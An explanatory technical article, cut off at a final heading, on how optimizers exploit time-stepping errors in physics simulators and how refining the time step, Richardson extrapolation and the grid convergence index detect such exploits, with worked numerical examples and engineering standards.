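# Refining the time step to test whether an optimizer has exploited a simulator

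## What is a discretization exploit, and what does refining the time step test?

A physics simulator predicts how bodies move by advancing them through many small steps of simulated time. Researchers often pair one with an optimizer, which is a search procedure such as a genetic algorithm or reinforcement learning. The optimizer tries many behaviors and keeps those that do best on some outcome, such as distance travelled or success at a task. Each time step introduces a small error, and a behavior can do well because of these errors. Such a behavior is a discretization exploit, and its good outcome disappears when the errors are removed. To check for one, a researcher can run a refinement test, which means simulating the chosen behavior again with smaller steps, or with a more exact way of computing each step, and comparing the outcomes.

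### Sims's swimmers

In a well-known early case, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with bodies of connected blocks and small neural networks that drove the joints. As *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) describes, he tested each of several hundred creatures at a task such as swimming in simulated water, selected the most successful, then copied, combined and randomly mutated their genes to make the next population.

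*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), an anthology of first-hand anecdotes, reports that Sims's simulator at first advanced time with the Euler method, the most basic stepping rule. This worked well for typical motion, but errors could accumulate when motion was faster. Evolution produced swimmers that quickly twitched small body parts, which gave them "free energy" and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

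Sims then patched the simulator. Lehman and colleagues do not say what the patch was, but the system Sims published in 1994 used a different rule, a fourth-order Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, which does extra computation at each step to estimate its error and adjusts the step size accordingly. Sims's simulator typically took between one and five steps for each thirtieth of a second. This change was very likely all or most of the patch. The story is weak evidence because it was published more than twenty years after the event, gives no step size or speed, and does not include a rerun of an old twitching swimmer under the new rule. However, the mechanism is easy to check on paper.

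### How a simulator steps through time

The laws of motion give the rate of change of a body's state, dx/dt = f(t, x, u), where x is the state (all positions and velocities), u is the controller's command, and f accounts for the forces. Nobody can solve this equation with a formula for anything as complicated as a walking robot, so the simulator works forward from the present state in small jumps. The physics step, h, is the simulated time each jump covers. The integrator is the rule that computes the next state from the present one. In the widely used robotics engine MuJoCo, for example, the program first computes the accelerations from the current state and control, and the integrator then advances the state and the clock by one step.

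Explicit Euler is the integrator that assumes the least:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + h · f(tₖ, xₖ, uₖ)

Explicit Euler takes the rate of change at the start of the step and treats it as constant until the end. DART, according to its *Numerical Methods Primer*, instead updates the velocities first and then uses the new velocities to move the positions. This is called semi-implicit or symplectic Euler, and it adds almost no computation. ArtiSynth's *Mechanical Models II*, part of the manual for a biomechanics simulator, says it conserves energy better than explicit Euler. Runge-Kutta methods evaluate the forces several times within one step and combine the results.

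Whichever rule the simulator uses, someone has to choose the time step h. In *CENIC*, a paper on simulating robots in contact with objects, Kurtz and Castro (2025) explain that small steps make the simulation slow, while large steps produce artifacts with no physical counterpart, such as bodies passing through each other (tunneling).

The control period is the interval between the controller's decisions, and it usually spans several physics steps. In *Human Imitated Bipedal Locomotion with Frequency Based Gait Generator Network* (2025), the simulator runs at 1,000 steps per second and the controller makes 100 decisions per second, so each command covers ten physics steps. Shortening both intervals together changes the controller's task as well as the accuracy of the simulation.

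*PhySA* (2026), a study of simulated humanoid walking, changed the physics step without changing the number of control decisions per simulated second. The standard setup had five physics steps in each control period of 0.015 seconds. The experiment lengthened the physics step to a sixtieth of a second and retrained the controller. Joint acceleration, the study's measure of jerkiness, increased nearly fivefold. *PhySA* attributes the increase to brief spikes in the contact forces that the shorter steps had averaged out. Because the experiment had only three training runs and retrained the controller under the longer step, the result cannot separate a change in the simulation from a change in the behavior. It does show that the physics step can have a large effect even though the controller never observes it.

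### Order of accuracy and the convergent limit

A model with an exact solution shows what happens as the time step h shrinks. *Computation*, a chapter of the MuJoCo engine's manual, describes a simple model of a slow-responding motor, whose activation w moves toward the commanded value u at the rate (u − w)/τ, where τ is a time constant. Euler's rule gives the update w + h(u − w)/τ, and the exact update is w + (u − w)(1 − e^(−h/τ)). The two agree as h goes to zero.

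If τ is one second and the motor starts at w = 0 with a command of u = 1, the true activation after one second is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.6321.

| Physics step h | Euler's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.6513 | 0.0192 |
| 0.05 s | 0.6415 | 0.0094 |
| 0.025 s | 0.6368 | 0.0046 |

The answers get closer to 0.6321. This is the convergent limit, the single value (or, for a whole motion, the single trajectory) that results approach as the step h shrinks to zero. Each halving of h roughly halves the error, so Euler is a first-order method. A method's order of accuracy is the power p for which the error shrinks like h to the p. Euler's total error is proportional to h because each step makes an error proportional to h², and a simulation of fixed length needs a number of steps proportional to 1/h. For a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, each halving divides the error by about sixteen.

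These rates hold only once h is small enough. If h exceeds 2τ in the motor example, Euler's answers swing from one side of the target to the other and grow without bound. *GA-Agent* (2026), a paper on evolving industrial controllers, gives the general form of this stability limit as |λ|h ≤ 2, where λ is the system's dominant rate (here 1/τ). Not every simulator converges to a limit as h shrinks. According to MuJoCo's manual, developers rarely investigate what the common step-by-step schemes for hard frictional contact tend to as the step shrinks.

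### Why twitching pays

The error in the motor example is harmless, but the error in simulating a weight on a frictionless spring is not. The weight's energy should stay constant, but each step of explicit Euler multiplies it by 1 + ω²h², where ω is the spring's angular frequency and h is the time step. This factor is greater than one for every step size. Over T seconds the simulator takes T/h steps, which together multiply the energy by roughly e^(ω²hT).

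The factor by which the energy grows is exponential in the square of the frequency. At h = 0.001 seconds, a spring that oscillates once per second gains about 4 percent in energy over a second, which is hard to notice. A spring that oscillates ten times per second ends that second with 51 times its initial energy. Sims's creatures differed from frictionless springs in that simulated water dragged on them and a controller pushed their joints, but the direction of the effect fits the anecdote. Rapid motion gains far more spurious energy than slow motion, and small parts are presumably the easiest to move rapidly.

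### Why an optimizer finds errors that ordinary use misses

An animator who simulates one swimming motion chooses it for reasons unrelated to the integrator, so the error may raise or lower the result, and for typical motion it is small. An optimizer's choice, however, depends on the error. Write the simulated outcome of a behavior b as J(b) + e(b), where J(b) is the outcome the equations imply and e(b) is the error from stepping. The optimizer compares only these sums and keeps the behaviors with the largest. Even if the errors average to zero over all behaviors, the winner's error will tend to be positive, because among behaviors of similar merit, the one with the most helpful error scores highest. The more candidates the search compares, the more extreme the errors it encounters.

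Evolution accumulates small gains. A creature that gains a little by twitching leaves offspring, some of which twitch faster, and the reward climbs steeply for fast motion. Evolution can also affect the time step itself, as when some later soft robots evolved bodies for which the simulator set a larger step.

*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system on a commercial physics engine in 1999 and early 2000. They generally used populations of 300 and runs of 50 to 100 generations, so a single run produced more than ten thousand creatures. Their physics step was generally 0.05 seconds. Despite limits on joint forces, creatures kept evolving that moved too violently for the engine at that step, and errors built up until the body parts flew apart. These were breakdowns more than exploits, and the researchers aborted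 any simulation in which they occurred. But the search had again led to fast, forceful motion, and Taylor and Massey concluded that evolutionary algorithms will "almost inevitably" run into such weaknesses. In *MuJoCo*, the engine's older manual, Todorov writes that simulation inside an optimization loop needs stringent accuracy because "optimizers automatically search for loopholes in the physics."

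The clearest recent figures come from a different kind of simulator, neural networks trained on recordings of a walking robot. The rebuilt simulators in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) accurately predicted recordings they had not seen, which is the ordinary-use test. Yet controllers trained inside the single-network versions fell in at most 0.2 percent of 512 imagined episodes and in all 80 of their episodes in physics. These failed controllers also reached situations 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the original, working controller did. The simulators' errors came from the data rather than from stepping through time, but the search selected for them in the same way, and accuracy on typical motion did not protect the result once the search could leave typical motion.

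Most simulators have improved since the Sims and Taylor–Massey episodes, but plain Euler is still used. The genetic algorithm in *GA-Agent* scores every candidate controller with fixed-step forward (explicit) Euler and no error estimate. The researchers chose h to keep the integration stable, going down to 0.001 seconds for a fast chemical reactor, and they state that all their results carry Euler's first-order error. None of this is evidence of an exploit, and the controllers may well be sound, but stability is a weaker property than accuracy. The spring simulation that multiplied its energy by 51 used a step that many users would consider small.

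### Numerical error and modelling error

A simulated result can be wrong because of numerical error or modelling error. Numerical error is the error in solving the equations. Modelling error is the difference between the equations and the real system, such as a wrong mass, a missing force, or a motor that follows commands more closely than any real motor could. Kurtz and Castro point out that commercial engineering software separates the two by letting users set a tolerance for numerical error, so any remaining disagreement with reality must come from modelling error.

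Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, draw a similar distinction using algebra. They recovered exact polynomial relations that a system's states must satisfy, then planted faults in simulators. Faults in physical parameters changed the relations, while faults in the integrator or the step size left them intact.

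A refinement test checks only for exploits of numerical error, and exploits of missing physics can look the same. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), an unconstrained controller for a robotic fish, trained in simulation, commanded a rapid oscillation that the real motor did not reproduce. The behavior resembles that of Sims's swimmer, but the fish simulator left out vortex shedding and other unsteady effects of water, and its coefficients came from moderate motion. The researchers suggest, without claiming to have proved it, that a learned controller will exploit whatever its simulator cannot distinguish. Shrinking h would solve the simulator's equations more accurately but would not add the missing effects.

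The cause of an exploit is not always obvious. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a legged robot for reinforcement learning research, reports controllers that earned high reward in simulation by jittering the feet, which slid the simulated robot forward but not the real one. The team fixed this by adjusting two parameters that set the softness and damping of contact. Because that changed the equations, the fix does not show whether the sliding came from the original contact model or from too large a time step. Running a jittering controller at the original settings with a smaller h would have helped distinguish the two, since sliding that persisted would point to the model and sliding that faded would point to the step.

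If an outcome follows from the equations, it should persist when the simulator solves them more accurately. To test this, the researcher holds the behavior fixed, computes its outcome at h, h/2, h/4 and so on, and checks how the results change. For the fast spring above, the energy after one second is 51 times the starting value at h = 0.001 seconds, about 7 times at half that step and 2.7 times at a quarter of it, approaching the true ratio of exactly 1. An optimizer that selected this spring for its energy would have selected a numerical artifact, and two extra simulations are enough to make the researcher suspect it.

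Lehman and colleagues also recount another of Sims's exploits, in which jumping creatures took advantage of a fault in the collision code. By touching the corners of two body parts together in a certain way, they shot into the air. Refining the time step would have been less useful for detecting this exploit, because the same faulty code runs at a smaller step.

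## How is a refinement test carried out?

To carry out a refinement test, a researcher saves the behavior, decides what will count as passing, and then reruns the simulation at three or more step sizes, keeping everything non-numerical fixed. The hard part is changing only the accuracy of the simulation. Simulators tie many settings to the physics step h, so a researcher who changes only h can end up testing a different robot.

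### Saving the behavior and setting the threshold

The researcher first stops the optimizer and saves the behavior. For a learned controller, this means saving the network's weights and any running averages used to rescale its inputs, since some training programs keep updating these averages while the controller runs. For an evolved creature, it means saving the body as well as the controller. The researcher also saves the starting state and switches off the random variation that learning algorithms add to actions to explore, unless the original score included it.

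The tester next chooses the outcome to measure and the pass threshold, before any rerun. The outcome should be a quantity measured in simulated time, such as the distance covered after ten seconds. A sensible threshold depends on why the optimizer's choice was interesting. If a gait was 30 percent faster than the best conventional gait, losing 2 percent of its speed under refinement hardly matters, but losing 25 percent makes it slower than the conventional one.

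In its handbook on models and simulations, NASA (2026) tells engineers who compare a simulation with real data to set their acceptance criteria before testing starts, so that the results do not bias their view of what is acceptable. The same reason applies to a refinement test, because someone who has spent weeks training a controller will find a 15 percent loss easier to excuse after seeing it.

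A pass-or-fail outcome, such as whether the robot fell, does not show how close the behavior is to failure. The researcher can also record a continuous quantity, such as the torso's lowest height, or measure the success rate over several hundred different starts.

### Keeping the control period fixed

Many programs define the control period as a number of physics steps. The bipedal walker described earlier takes ten physics steps per command and makes 100 decisions per second. If the researcher halves the time step but leaves the count at ten, the controller makes 200 decisions per second. The researcher has to raise the count to twenty to keep the original control period.

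A controller that decides twice as often reacts sooner, and each of its commands lasts half as long. Any part of the controller that is timed by the number of decisions also runs at the wrong speed. A gait rhythm that advances by a fixed amount at each decision runs twice as fast, and a memory of the last five observations covers half as much time. If the robot falls after these changes, the fall is not evidence of numerical error.

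*Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) formalizes this for a system that moves in continuous time. Each choice of interval between actions defines its own decision problem, with its own rule for which state follows an action, its own reward per decision and its own discount factor. The discount factor is a number below one by which a learning algorithm multiplies a future reward for every decision that separates it from the present. To keep the problems comparable, the reward per decision must be proportional to the interval, and the discount factor must be γ raised to the power of the interval, where γ is the discount factor per unit of time. If the discount factor stays fixed instead, refining the time step shortens the controller's planning horizon. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 decisions, which is one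 second at 100 decisions per second and half a second at 200.

The horizon matters mainly in training, which a refinement test does not repeat, but the reward scaling also affects a frozen controller's score. A robot that earns one point per decision for staying upright collects 1,000 points in ten seconds at the original control period and 2,000 at half that period. If the program ends each episode after 1,000 decisions rather than after ten seconds, the robot has to stay upright for only five seconds at the shorter period.

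Even a correctly scaled score depends slightly on the control period. In *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, De Asis and Sutton (2024) point out that the usual discounted sum approximates an integral over time, but takes the discount from the start of each interval and the reward from its end. They compared it with a sum that takes both from the end, using a million random three-second signals of each of two types. The usual sum was further from the true integral in every setting. With a discount of 0.5 per second, the mismatch inflates the sum by about 2 percent at a control period of 0.03 seconds and about 1 percent at 0.015 seconds. Halving the control period could therefore change the score by about 1 percent even if the robot's motion stayed the same. Researchers can avoid this by comparing distance travelled, or another physical quantity, at a fixed simulated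 time.

### Keeping the physics and the random disturbances fixed

Masses, friction coefficients, motor strengths and terrain shape must stay the same at every step size. Some engines calculate contact stiffness or damping from the physics step, so these can change even when nobody edits the model.

The researcher also has to decide how often the simulated motors update. Many learned controllers output target joint angles, and a simple servo inside the simulator turns each target into a torque at every physics step. Refining the step therefore makes the servo update more often. If the servo represents an ideal spring and damper, the smaller step simulates it more accurately. If it represents a digital circuit that updates 1,000 times per second, the researcher should keep it at that rate, for the same reason that the control period is kept fixed.

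Reusing a random seed does not guarantee the same disturbances. If a program draws a random push at every physics step, halving h doubles the number of draws, so the pushes no longer arrive at the same times. Their combined effect also weakens, because independent pushes partly cancel and halving the step halves the variance of the momentum they deliver over a fixed time. Generating the disturbances once, as a function of simulated time, and applying the same record at every level avoids both problems. The European Union's rules for approving automated vehicles contain a related requirement that a manufacturer characterize the variance of any random model in its simulation and be able to rerun it deterministically.

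### Refining the step and the solver separately

The first rerun uses the original step h. If it does not reproduce the original score, the researcher has failed to save something needed to repeat the run, and finer runs would mean little. The next runs use h/2, h/4 and preferably h/8. Estimating how fast the error shrinks requires at least three results, because the calculation has three unknowns: the limit, the size of the error and its order.

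The refinement ratio, r, does not have to be two. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a guide to checking airflow simulations, recommends a ratio of at least 1.1, so that the change in discretization error can be distinguished from other errors. In a robot simulation, every control period must also contain a whole number of physics steps. *PhySA*'s standard humanoid simulation, which takes five steps per control period, could be refined to 10, 20 and 40 steps, or to 7 and 10 with less computation.

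Simulators often have other numerical settings besides the physics step. Many calculate the contact forces in each step iteratively, stopping when the remaining error falls below the solver tolerance or when they reach a cap on iterations. If the solver always stops at the cap, tightening the tolerance changes nothing. NASA's handbook lists convergence tolerances and iteration limits separately from step size as sources of numerical error, and it mentions reaching the cap before convergence as a condition that programs should check for.

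A loose solver can spoil the refinement of h in two ways. It may leave an error that does not depend on h, so that the results converge to a wrong value, or its errors may accumulate over the larger number of steps. An error of one micrometer per step adds up to at most one millimeter over 1,000 steps, but to as much as eight millimeters over 8,000. It is therefore best to tighten the tolerance and raise the cap at the original h until the outcome stops changing, and only then shrink h. If the outcome collapses before h is reduced, the behavior depended on solver error.

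Rounding limits how small h can be. Suppose a body 100 meters from the origin moves at 0.1 meters per second, and the simulator stores positions in single precision, as programs on graphics processors often do. At h = 0.0001 seconds, the body should move 0.00001 meters per step, but neighboring single-precision numbers near 100 are about 0.0000076 apart. The computer rounds each movement down to that spacing, so the body moves 24 percent too slowly. Double precision removes the problem at any practical step size.

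### Replay and closed-loop rerun

A replay feeds the recorded actions into the finer simulation unchanged, holding each for its original control period. In a closed-loop rerun, the controller instead chooses new actions in response to the new states.

The replay tests the recorded motion. If the same commands carry a swimmer just as far at h/8, the original motion was close to what the equations imply. If they do not, the original motion was not an accurate solution for those commands, but this alone is weak evidence of an exploit. A walking robot constantly corrects its balance, and a replay applies those corrections at their recorded times even if they no longer suit the robot's motion. Small differences can then grow exponentially until the robot falls, even if the errors in the original simulation never helped it. Replays are most useful for short motions and for motions that are stable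 without feedback, such as swimming in a thick fluid.

The closed-loop rerun tests the controller. If the results converge and the good outcome is gone, the behavior was a discretization exploit. The rerun does not show how the controller used the error. It may have gained energy from the integrator, as Sims's swimmers did, or it may have fitted its timing so closely to the coarse simulator's responses that it fails when they change. A record of the energy in the original run can help distinguish the two, since energy that appears without any work by the motors points to the integrator.

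When the optimizer produces a fixed list of commands, the replay is the whole test. Reinforcement learning usually produces a controller that reacts to the simulation, so the closed-loop rerun should determine the result.

Both the replay and the closed-loop rerun are still worth running for a reactive controller. If the replay fails and the closed-loop rerun succeeds, the recorded motion was inaccurate but the controller can still do the task, as expected of a robot that balances. If both fail, the case for an exploit is much stronger. If the replay succeeds and the closed-loop rerun fails, the researcher should suspect a problem with the test. When the replay passes through nearly the same states as the original run, a deterministic controller should choose nearly the same actions, unless it is extremely sensitive or its inputs have changed. One input that might change is a velocity reading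 that the program computes from the last two physics steps.

### Observed order, extrapolation and the grid convergence index

Once the runs are complete, the researcher can estimate both the limit and the remaining error. Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the outcomes at steps h, rh and r²h, so that f₁ is the finest result. If h is small enough, each outcome equals the limit f₀ plus an error proportional to the step raised to the power p:

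f₁ = f₀ + C·hᵖ, f₂ = f₀ + C·(rh)ᵖ, f₃ = f₀ + C·(r²h)ᵖ

Subtracting neighboring results removes f₀, and dividing the two differences removes C. The ratio (f₃ − f₂)/(f₂ − f₁) is then exactly rᵖ, which gives the observed order:

p = ln((f₃ − f₂)/(f₂ − f₁)) / ln r

With p known, the same equations give an estimate of the limit. This is Richardson extrapolation:

f₀ ≈ f₁ + (f₁ − f₂)/(rᵖ − 1)

In 1994 the fluid dynamics researcher Patrick Roache proposed, in *Perspective*, a standard way to report the remaining uncertainty, which he called the grid convergence index (GCI). Researchers in fluid dynamics refine a spatial grid more often than a time step, but the formula works for both:

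GCI = F · |(f₂ − f₁)/f₁| / (rᵖ − 1)

F is a safety factor. The NPARC Alliance recommends F = 3 when only two results are available and F = 1.25 when there are three or more. Roache's idea was to convert the result of any refinement test into the change expected from halving the grid spacing with a second-order method. In that case rᵖ − 1 is 3, so F = 3 cancels it and the index equals the relative change between the two results.

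The plain relative change is a poor measure of error in general, because barely refining the time step can make it small even when the error is large. The oscillator in the next example should keep its initial energy, but a coarse run of 100 steps ends with 2.70 times that energy. Refining to 110 steps lowers this figure to 2.47. A reader who saw only this 9 percent change might think the result had nearly converged.

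All three formulas assume that h is in the asymptotic range, meaning it is small enough for a single power of h to dominate the error. Phillips and Roy (2014) state that Richardson extrapolation is accurate only in this range. Observed orders can also be unreliable, as *Comparison of full field and integrated CFD convergence* (2024) reports for orders computed at every point of three simulated flows. The researcher should therefore compare the observed order with the integrator's known order. An observed order of 4 from a first-order method is a sign that something is wrong.

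The NPARC Alliance also suggests computing the index for the coarser pair of results and for the finer pair, then checking that the first divided by rᵖ times the second is close to 1. In its example, an airflow simulation on three grids gives values of 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050 for the pressure recovered in a supersonic inlet. The observed order is 1.79 against a theoretical 2, the extrapolated value is 0.9713, the index is about 0.1 percent, and the ratio is 1.002. This check is weaker than it looks if p comes from the same three results, because the ratio then simplifies to f₁/f₂, which is near 1 whenever the two finest results are close together. A fourth run is more informative because it provides a second, partly independent value of p.

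### A worked example

Suppose the frictionless spring from earlier now has an angular frequency of one radian per second. Under explicit Euler with time step h, the ratio of final to initial energy after ten seconds is (1 + h²) raised to the power 10/h, whereas the true ratio is 1. Suppose also that an optimizer selected this motion for its energy gain at h = 0.1 seconds.

| Physics step h | Steps in 10 s | Energy ratio | Observed order (this row and the two above) | Extrapolated limit with p = 1 (this row and the one above) |
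|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 100 | 2.705 | | |
| 0.05 s | 200 | 1.648 | | 0.59 |
| 0.025 s | 400 | 1.284 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.0125 s | 800 | 1.133 | 1.27 | 0.98 |

For the last three rows, the differences are 1.648 − 1.284 = 0.364 and 1.284 − 1.133 = 0.151. Their ratio is about 2.41, so the observed order is ln 2.41 / ln 2 = 1.27. The order should approach Euler's known value of 1, but it does so slowly because the energy ratio is close to e^(10h) = 1 + 10h + 50h² + …. The h² term is half as large as the h term at h = 0.1 and one sixteenth as large at h = 0.0125. The early runs are outside the asymptotic range, so extrapolating from the first two replaces the false energy gain with a false loss, at a ratio of 0.59.

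Extrapolation from the last two runs gives 0.98 with the known order of 1 and 1.03 with the observed order of 1.27. The true value lies between these estimates. With the observed order and a safety factor of 1.25, the grid convergence index is 11.8 percent of the result at the finest time step, 1.133. The error band around that result extends down to 0.9997, so it only just includes the true value, even with the safety factor.

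Rejecting the behavior doesn't take this much precision. If the researcher had required it to keep half of its original 170 percent energy gain, it would have failed at the first halving of the time step, when the gain was 65 percent. The later runs show the trend and make it much harder to argue that the gain would level off at a useful value.

### Step doubling

Some integrators make the same comparison at every step. In step doubling, the integrator advances the state once with a full step and again with two half steps, and uses the difference between the two results to estimate the error.

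Suppose the same oscillator starts at position 1 with zero velocity. One explicit Euler step of 0.1 seconds leaves the position at 1, while two steps of 0.05 seconds bring it to 0.9975. Richardson's method divides the difference, 0.0025, by 2ᵖ − 1, which is 1 for a first-order method, so the estimated error of the finer result is also 0.0025. The exact position is cos 0.1, or 0.9950, so the actual error matches the estimate.

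There are cheaper ways to get two estimates. Kurtz and Castro describe the Dormand–Prince integrator, which computes one estimate of fifth order and one of fourth order and compares them. Whatever the source of the estimates, an error-controlled integrator accepts the step if their difference e is below the user's tolerance ε. Otherwise it rejects the step and tries again with a new size:

h_new = h · (ε/e)^(1/q)

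Here the estimated error of a single step is proportional to the step size raised to the power q. For the Euler example, q is 2, because halving a step divides that step's error by four. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the integrator would reject the step of 0.1 seconds and try 0.1 · (0.0001/0.0025)^(1/2), or 0.02 seconds.

With such an integrator, a researcher refines the tolerance instead of h, and should check how much this shortens the steps. By the formula above, halving the typical step with a fifth-order error estimate requires a tolerance 32 times smaller. A tolerance ten times smaller shortens the steps by a factor of only about 1.6.

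With error control, the researcher still needs to run the behavior at several tolerances and compare the final outcomes. The tolerance limits only the error that each step adds, and these errors can accumulate or grow over thousands of steps.

### Three possible results

The outcome is the same if the finer runs stay within the threshold and the differences between them shrink at roughly the expected rate. In that case, the behavior did not depend on stepping errors of the size that the test removed. If the results agree to the last digit, however, the program may have ignored the new setting. Counting the steps it took shows whether it did.

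**Convergence to a different outcome.** The oscillator is an example, with an energy ratio that starts at 2.705 and approaches 1 as the step shrinks. A behavior can converge to a different value and still pass the test. A gait that covers 10 meters at the original step and approaches 9.6 meters has a small numerical error and may pass easily. The limit can even be better than the original result, which means the errors were making the behavior perform worse. The researcher should compare the estimated limit with the threshold, allowing for uncertainty in the estimate. If the finest run passes narrowly but the extrapolated limit fails, it is worth halving the step again.

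**The results may not converge.** For example, a robot might cover 10, 6, 9 and 4 meters in four runs, each with half the time step of the one before. The differences between neighboring runs alternate in sign, so calculating the observed order would require the logarithm of a negative number. If the differences keep the same sign but grow, the observed order is negative. In either case, the steps may still be too large, the random disturbances may differ between runs, the motion may be chaotic, or the simulator's contact model may not approach a limit as the step shrinks. The researcher can try smaller steps and can repeat the run at one step size from slightly different starting positions. If the distance varies as much among these repeats as it does between step sizes, the researcher should compare only averages over many runs. Until the distances or their averages converge, the test provides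 no evidence for or against an exploit.

### What the test costs

Halving the time step doubles the number of steps, so runs at h, h/2, h/4 and h/8 together take as much computation as 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 runs at h, while the first three alone take as much as seven. Each new level requires slightly more computation than all the earlier ones combined, so a fifth would bring the total to 31. The runs are independent, so a researcher with several processors can finish four levels in the time of eight runs at h.

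This is little computation compared with the search. In one of Taylor and Massey's runs, which simulated ten thousand or more creatures, testing the winner at four levels would have added the equivalent of about 0.15 percent more simulations. The test takes more computation if the outcome is an average. A controller scored over 100 random starts needs the equivalent of 1,500 ordinary runs. But the controller makes the same number of decisions at every level, so if a large neural network takes up most of the computing time, the test takes less than 15 times as long as the original evaluation.

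Smaller refinement ratios save more computation. Going from five physics steps per control period to seven and then ten takes as much computation as 1 + 1.4 + 2 = 4.4 ordinary runs, compared with seven for two halvings. However, the finest step is only half the original, so the test removes less of the error and the estimate of the limit is less certain.

### Engineering standards

Engineers call this kind of check "calculation verification" or "solution verification". They distinguish it from code verification, which tests whether the program correctly implements the equations, and from validation, which compares the simulation with reality.

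The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has the most detailed procedure, in its standard V&V 20 for fluid dynamics and heat transfer. Its five steps build on Roache's index and use three systematically refined grids to calculate the observed order and the extrapolated value. DIN Media's catalogue *ASME standards* lists the 2009 standard as current, with a modification from 2024. ASME has since added more general documents, including *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022), which standardizes the vocabulary, and *Guide to a Model Life Cycle Approach* (2026), which covers verification and validation over the life of a model.

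NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) requires engineers to verify a model but only recommends that they record estimates of numerical error. It applies to a project only where the project's own directives call for it. Like a refinement test, the solution verification it describes is done each time the model is used, not just when it is released. The method in NASA's 2026 handbook is to vary the solver tolerances and the time sampling until the solution appears to have settled. If the project then uses coarser settings to save time, the difference from the settled solution becomes part of the stated uncertainty. The handbook warns that a converged solution may still be inaccurate, which only comparison with real data can reveal.

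European Union law requires calculation verification from manufacturers that use simulation to win approval for fully automated vehicles. Under the regulation on EUR-Lex, they must document estimates of numerical error, such as errors from discretization, rounding and the convergence of iterative procedures, and keep these errors small enough not to affect validation. They must also show that they searched widely enough for combinations of inputs that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic. The regulation does not prescribe a number of step sizes or a formula. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it in March 2026, mainly to cover automated parking, but did not change the simulation requirements.

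The United Nations adopted rules on automated driving in June 2026, and the vehicle-regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the new regulation as number 185. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. The draft of the accompanying global regulation required manufacturers to document numerical error estimates, according to *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, an article by rFpro, which sells driving simulators.

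Most of these rules concern the simulation tool, and an engineer could satisfy many of them with a convergence study on ordinary driving or flight. Such a study would not protect against an optimizer, which can find motions where the errors are much larger. Aerodynamic designers face the same difficulty when they optimize a wing's shape. In its tutorial, MDO Lab, a research group at the University of Michigan, tells them to repeat the convergence study on the optimized result, because a grid fine enough for the starting shape may be too coarse for the shape the optimizer found.

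## Why re-simulate the chosen behavior instead of optimizing again at a smaller step?

A researcher who suspects a discretization exploit could run the search again at h/2 and h/4 and check whether the best score stays the same. Unlike a refinement test, this lets each search choose a different behavior. A smaller step may remove one exploit but allow another, so the best scores can agree closely even when all of them are false. This happens at every step size in a small problem from optimal control, the mathematics of choosing commands that minimize an objective.

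### A false optimum that never changes

The example comes from Dontchev, Hager and Veliov (2000), in *Second-Order Runge–Kutta Approximations in Control Constrained Optimal Control*. A system has one state, x, which starts at 1 and changes at the rate x' = 0.5x + u, where u is the control. The task is to choose u from t = 0 to t = 1 so as to minimize

½ ∫ (u² + 2x²) dt

Left alone, x grows, and the cost is 1.718. The best control pushes x gently toward zero and costs about 0.864.

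The simulator uses a two-stage Runge-Kutta method called the explicit midpoint rule. It first estimates the state halfway through the step, then uses the rate of change there to cross the whole step:

xₖ₊½ = xₖ + (h/2)(0.5xₖ + uₖ)

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + h(0.5xₖ₊½ + uₖ₊½)

The optimizer chooses two control values per step, uₖ at the start and uₖ₊½ at the midpoint. The program computes the cost from the midpoint values alone, adding (h/2)(uₖ₊½² + 2xₖ₊½²) at each step. This method is second-order accurate for a smooth control chosen in advance, so a convergence study on ordinary inputs would not reveal a problem.

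The flaw is that the cost doesn't include uₖ, so the optimizer can make uₖ arbitrarily large without penalty. If xₖ is 1 and uₖ is −(4 + h)/(2h), the first equation gives a midpoint state of 1 + h/4 − (4 + h)/4, which is exactly 0. If the midpoint control is also 0, the second equation adds nothing to xₖ, so xₖ₊₁ is 1 and the same choice works at the next step. Every midpoint then has zero state and zero control, so the reported cost is exactly 0, the lowest possible.

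The table compares this reported cost with the actual cost of the chosen control. The last column comes from joining the control values with straight lines, continuing the pattern to t = 1, and solving the original equation accurately.

| Physics step h | Control at the start of each step | Reported cost | True cost of that control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −20.5 | 0 | 106 |
| 0.05 | −40.5 | 0 | 443 |
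| 0.025 | −80.5 | 0 | 1,814 |

The reported costs agree perfectly, and Richardson extrapolation from them would give a limit of 0 with no estimated error. But the behavior's spikes are about 2/h high, so each halving of the step roughly quadruples the true cost. Even the mildest of the three controls has a true cost over sixty times that of leaving the system alone.

### Re-simulating the first control

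A refinement test keeps the control the optimizer found at h = 0.1 and changes only the time step. That control is −20.5 at times 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and 0 halfway between them. A rerun at h = 0.05 also needs values at times such as 0.025, where linear interpolation gives −10.25.

In the first new step, the midpoint state is 1 + 0.025(0.5 − 20.5) = 0.5. The state at t = 0.05 is therefore 1 + 0.05(0.25 − 10.25), which is also 0.5. A second step brings x to 0.00016 at t = 0.1, where the original simulation gave 1. The control keeps pushing in the same direction, and x reaches about −11.7 by the end.

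The rerun at h = 0.05, after one halving of the step, gives a cost of 88.7, which was enough to reject the behavior. Reruns at 0.025 and 0.0125 give 101.9 and 105.2. The differences between successive costs shrink by a factor of four, as they should for a second-order method, and the costs approach 106.3.

The exact figure depends on the interpolation. The original problem has no control value at t = 1, and leaving the control at 0 after t = 0.95 lowers the limit to 102.6. The limit rises above 140 if each value is held constant until the next one. The control still fails under all of these choices. Most robot controllers don't require this choice, because the simulator holds each command constant for one control period.

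### When do the discrete optima converge?

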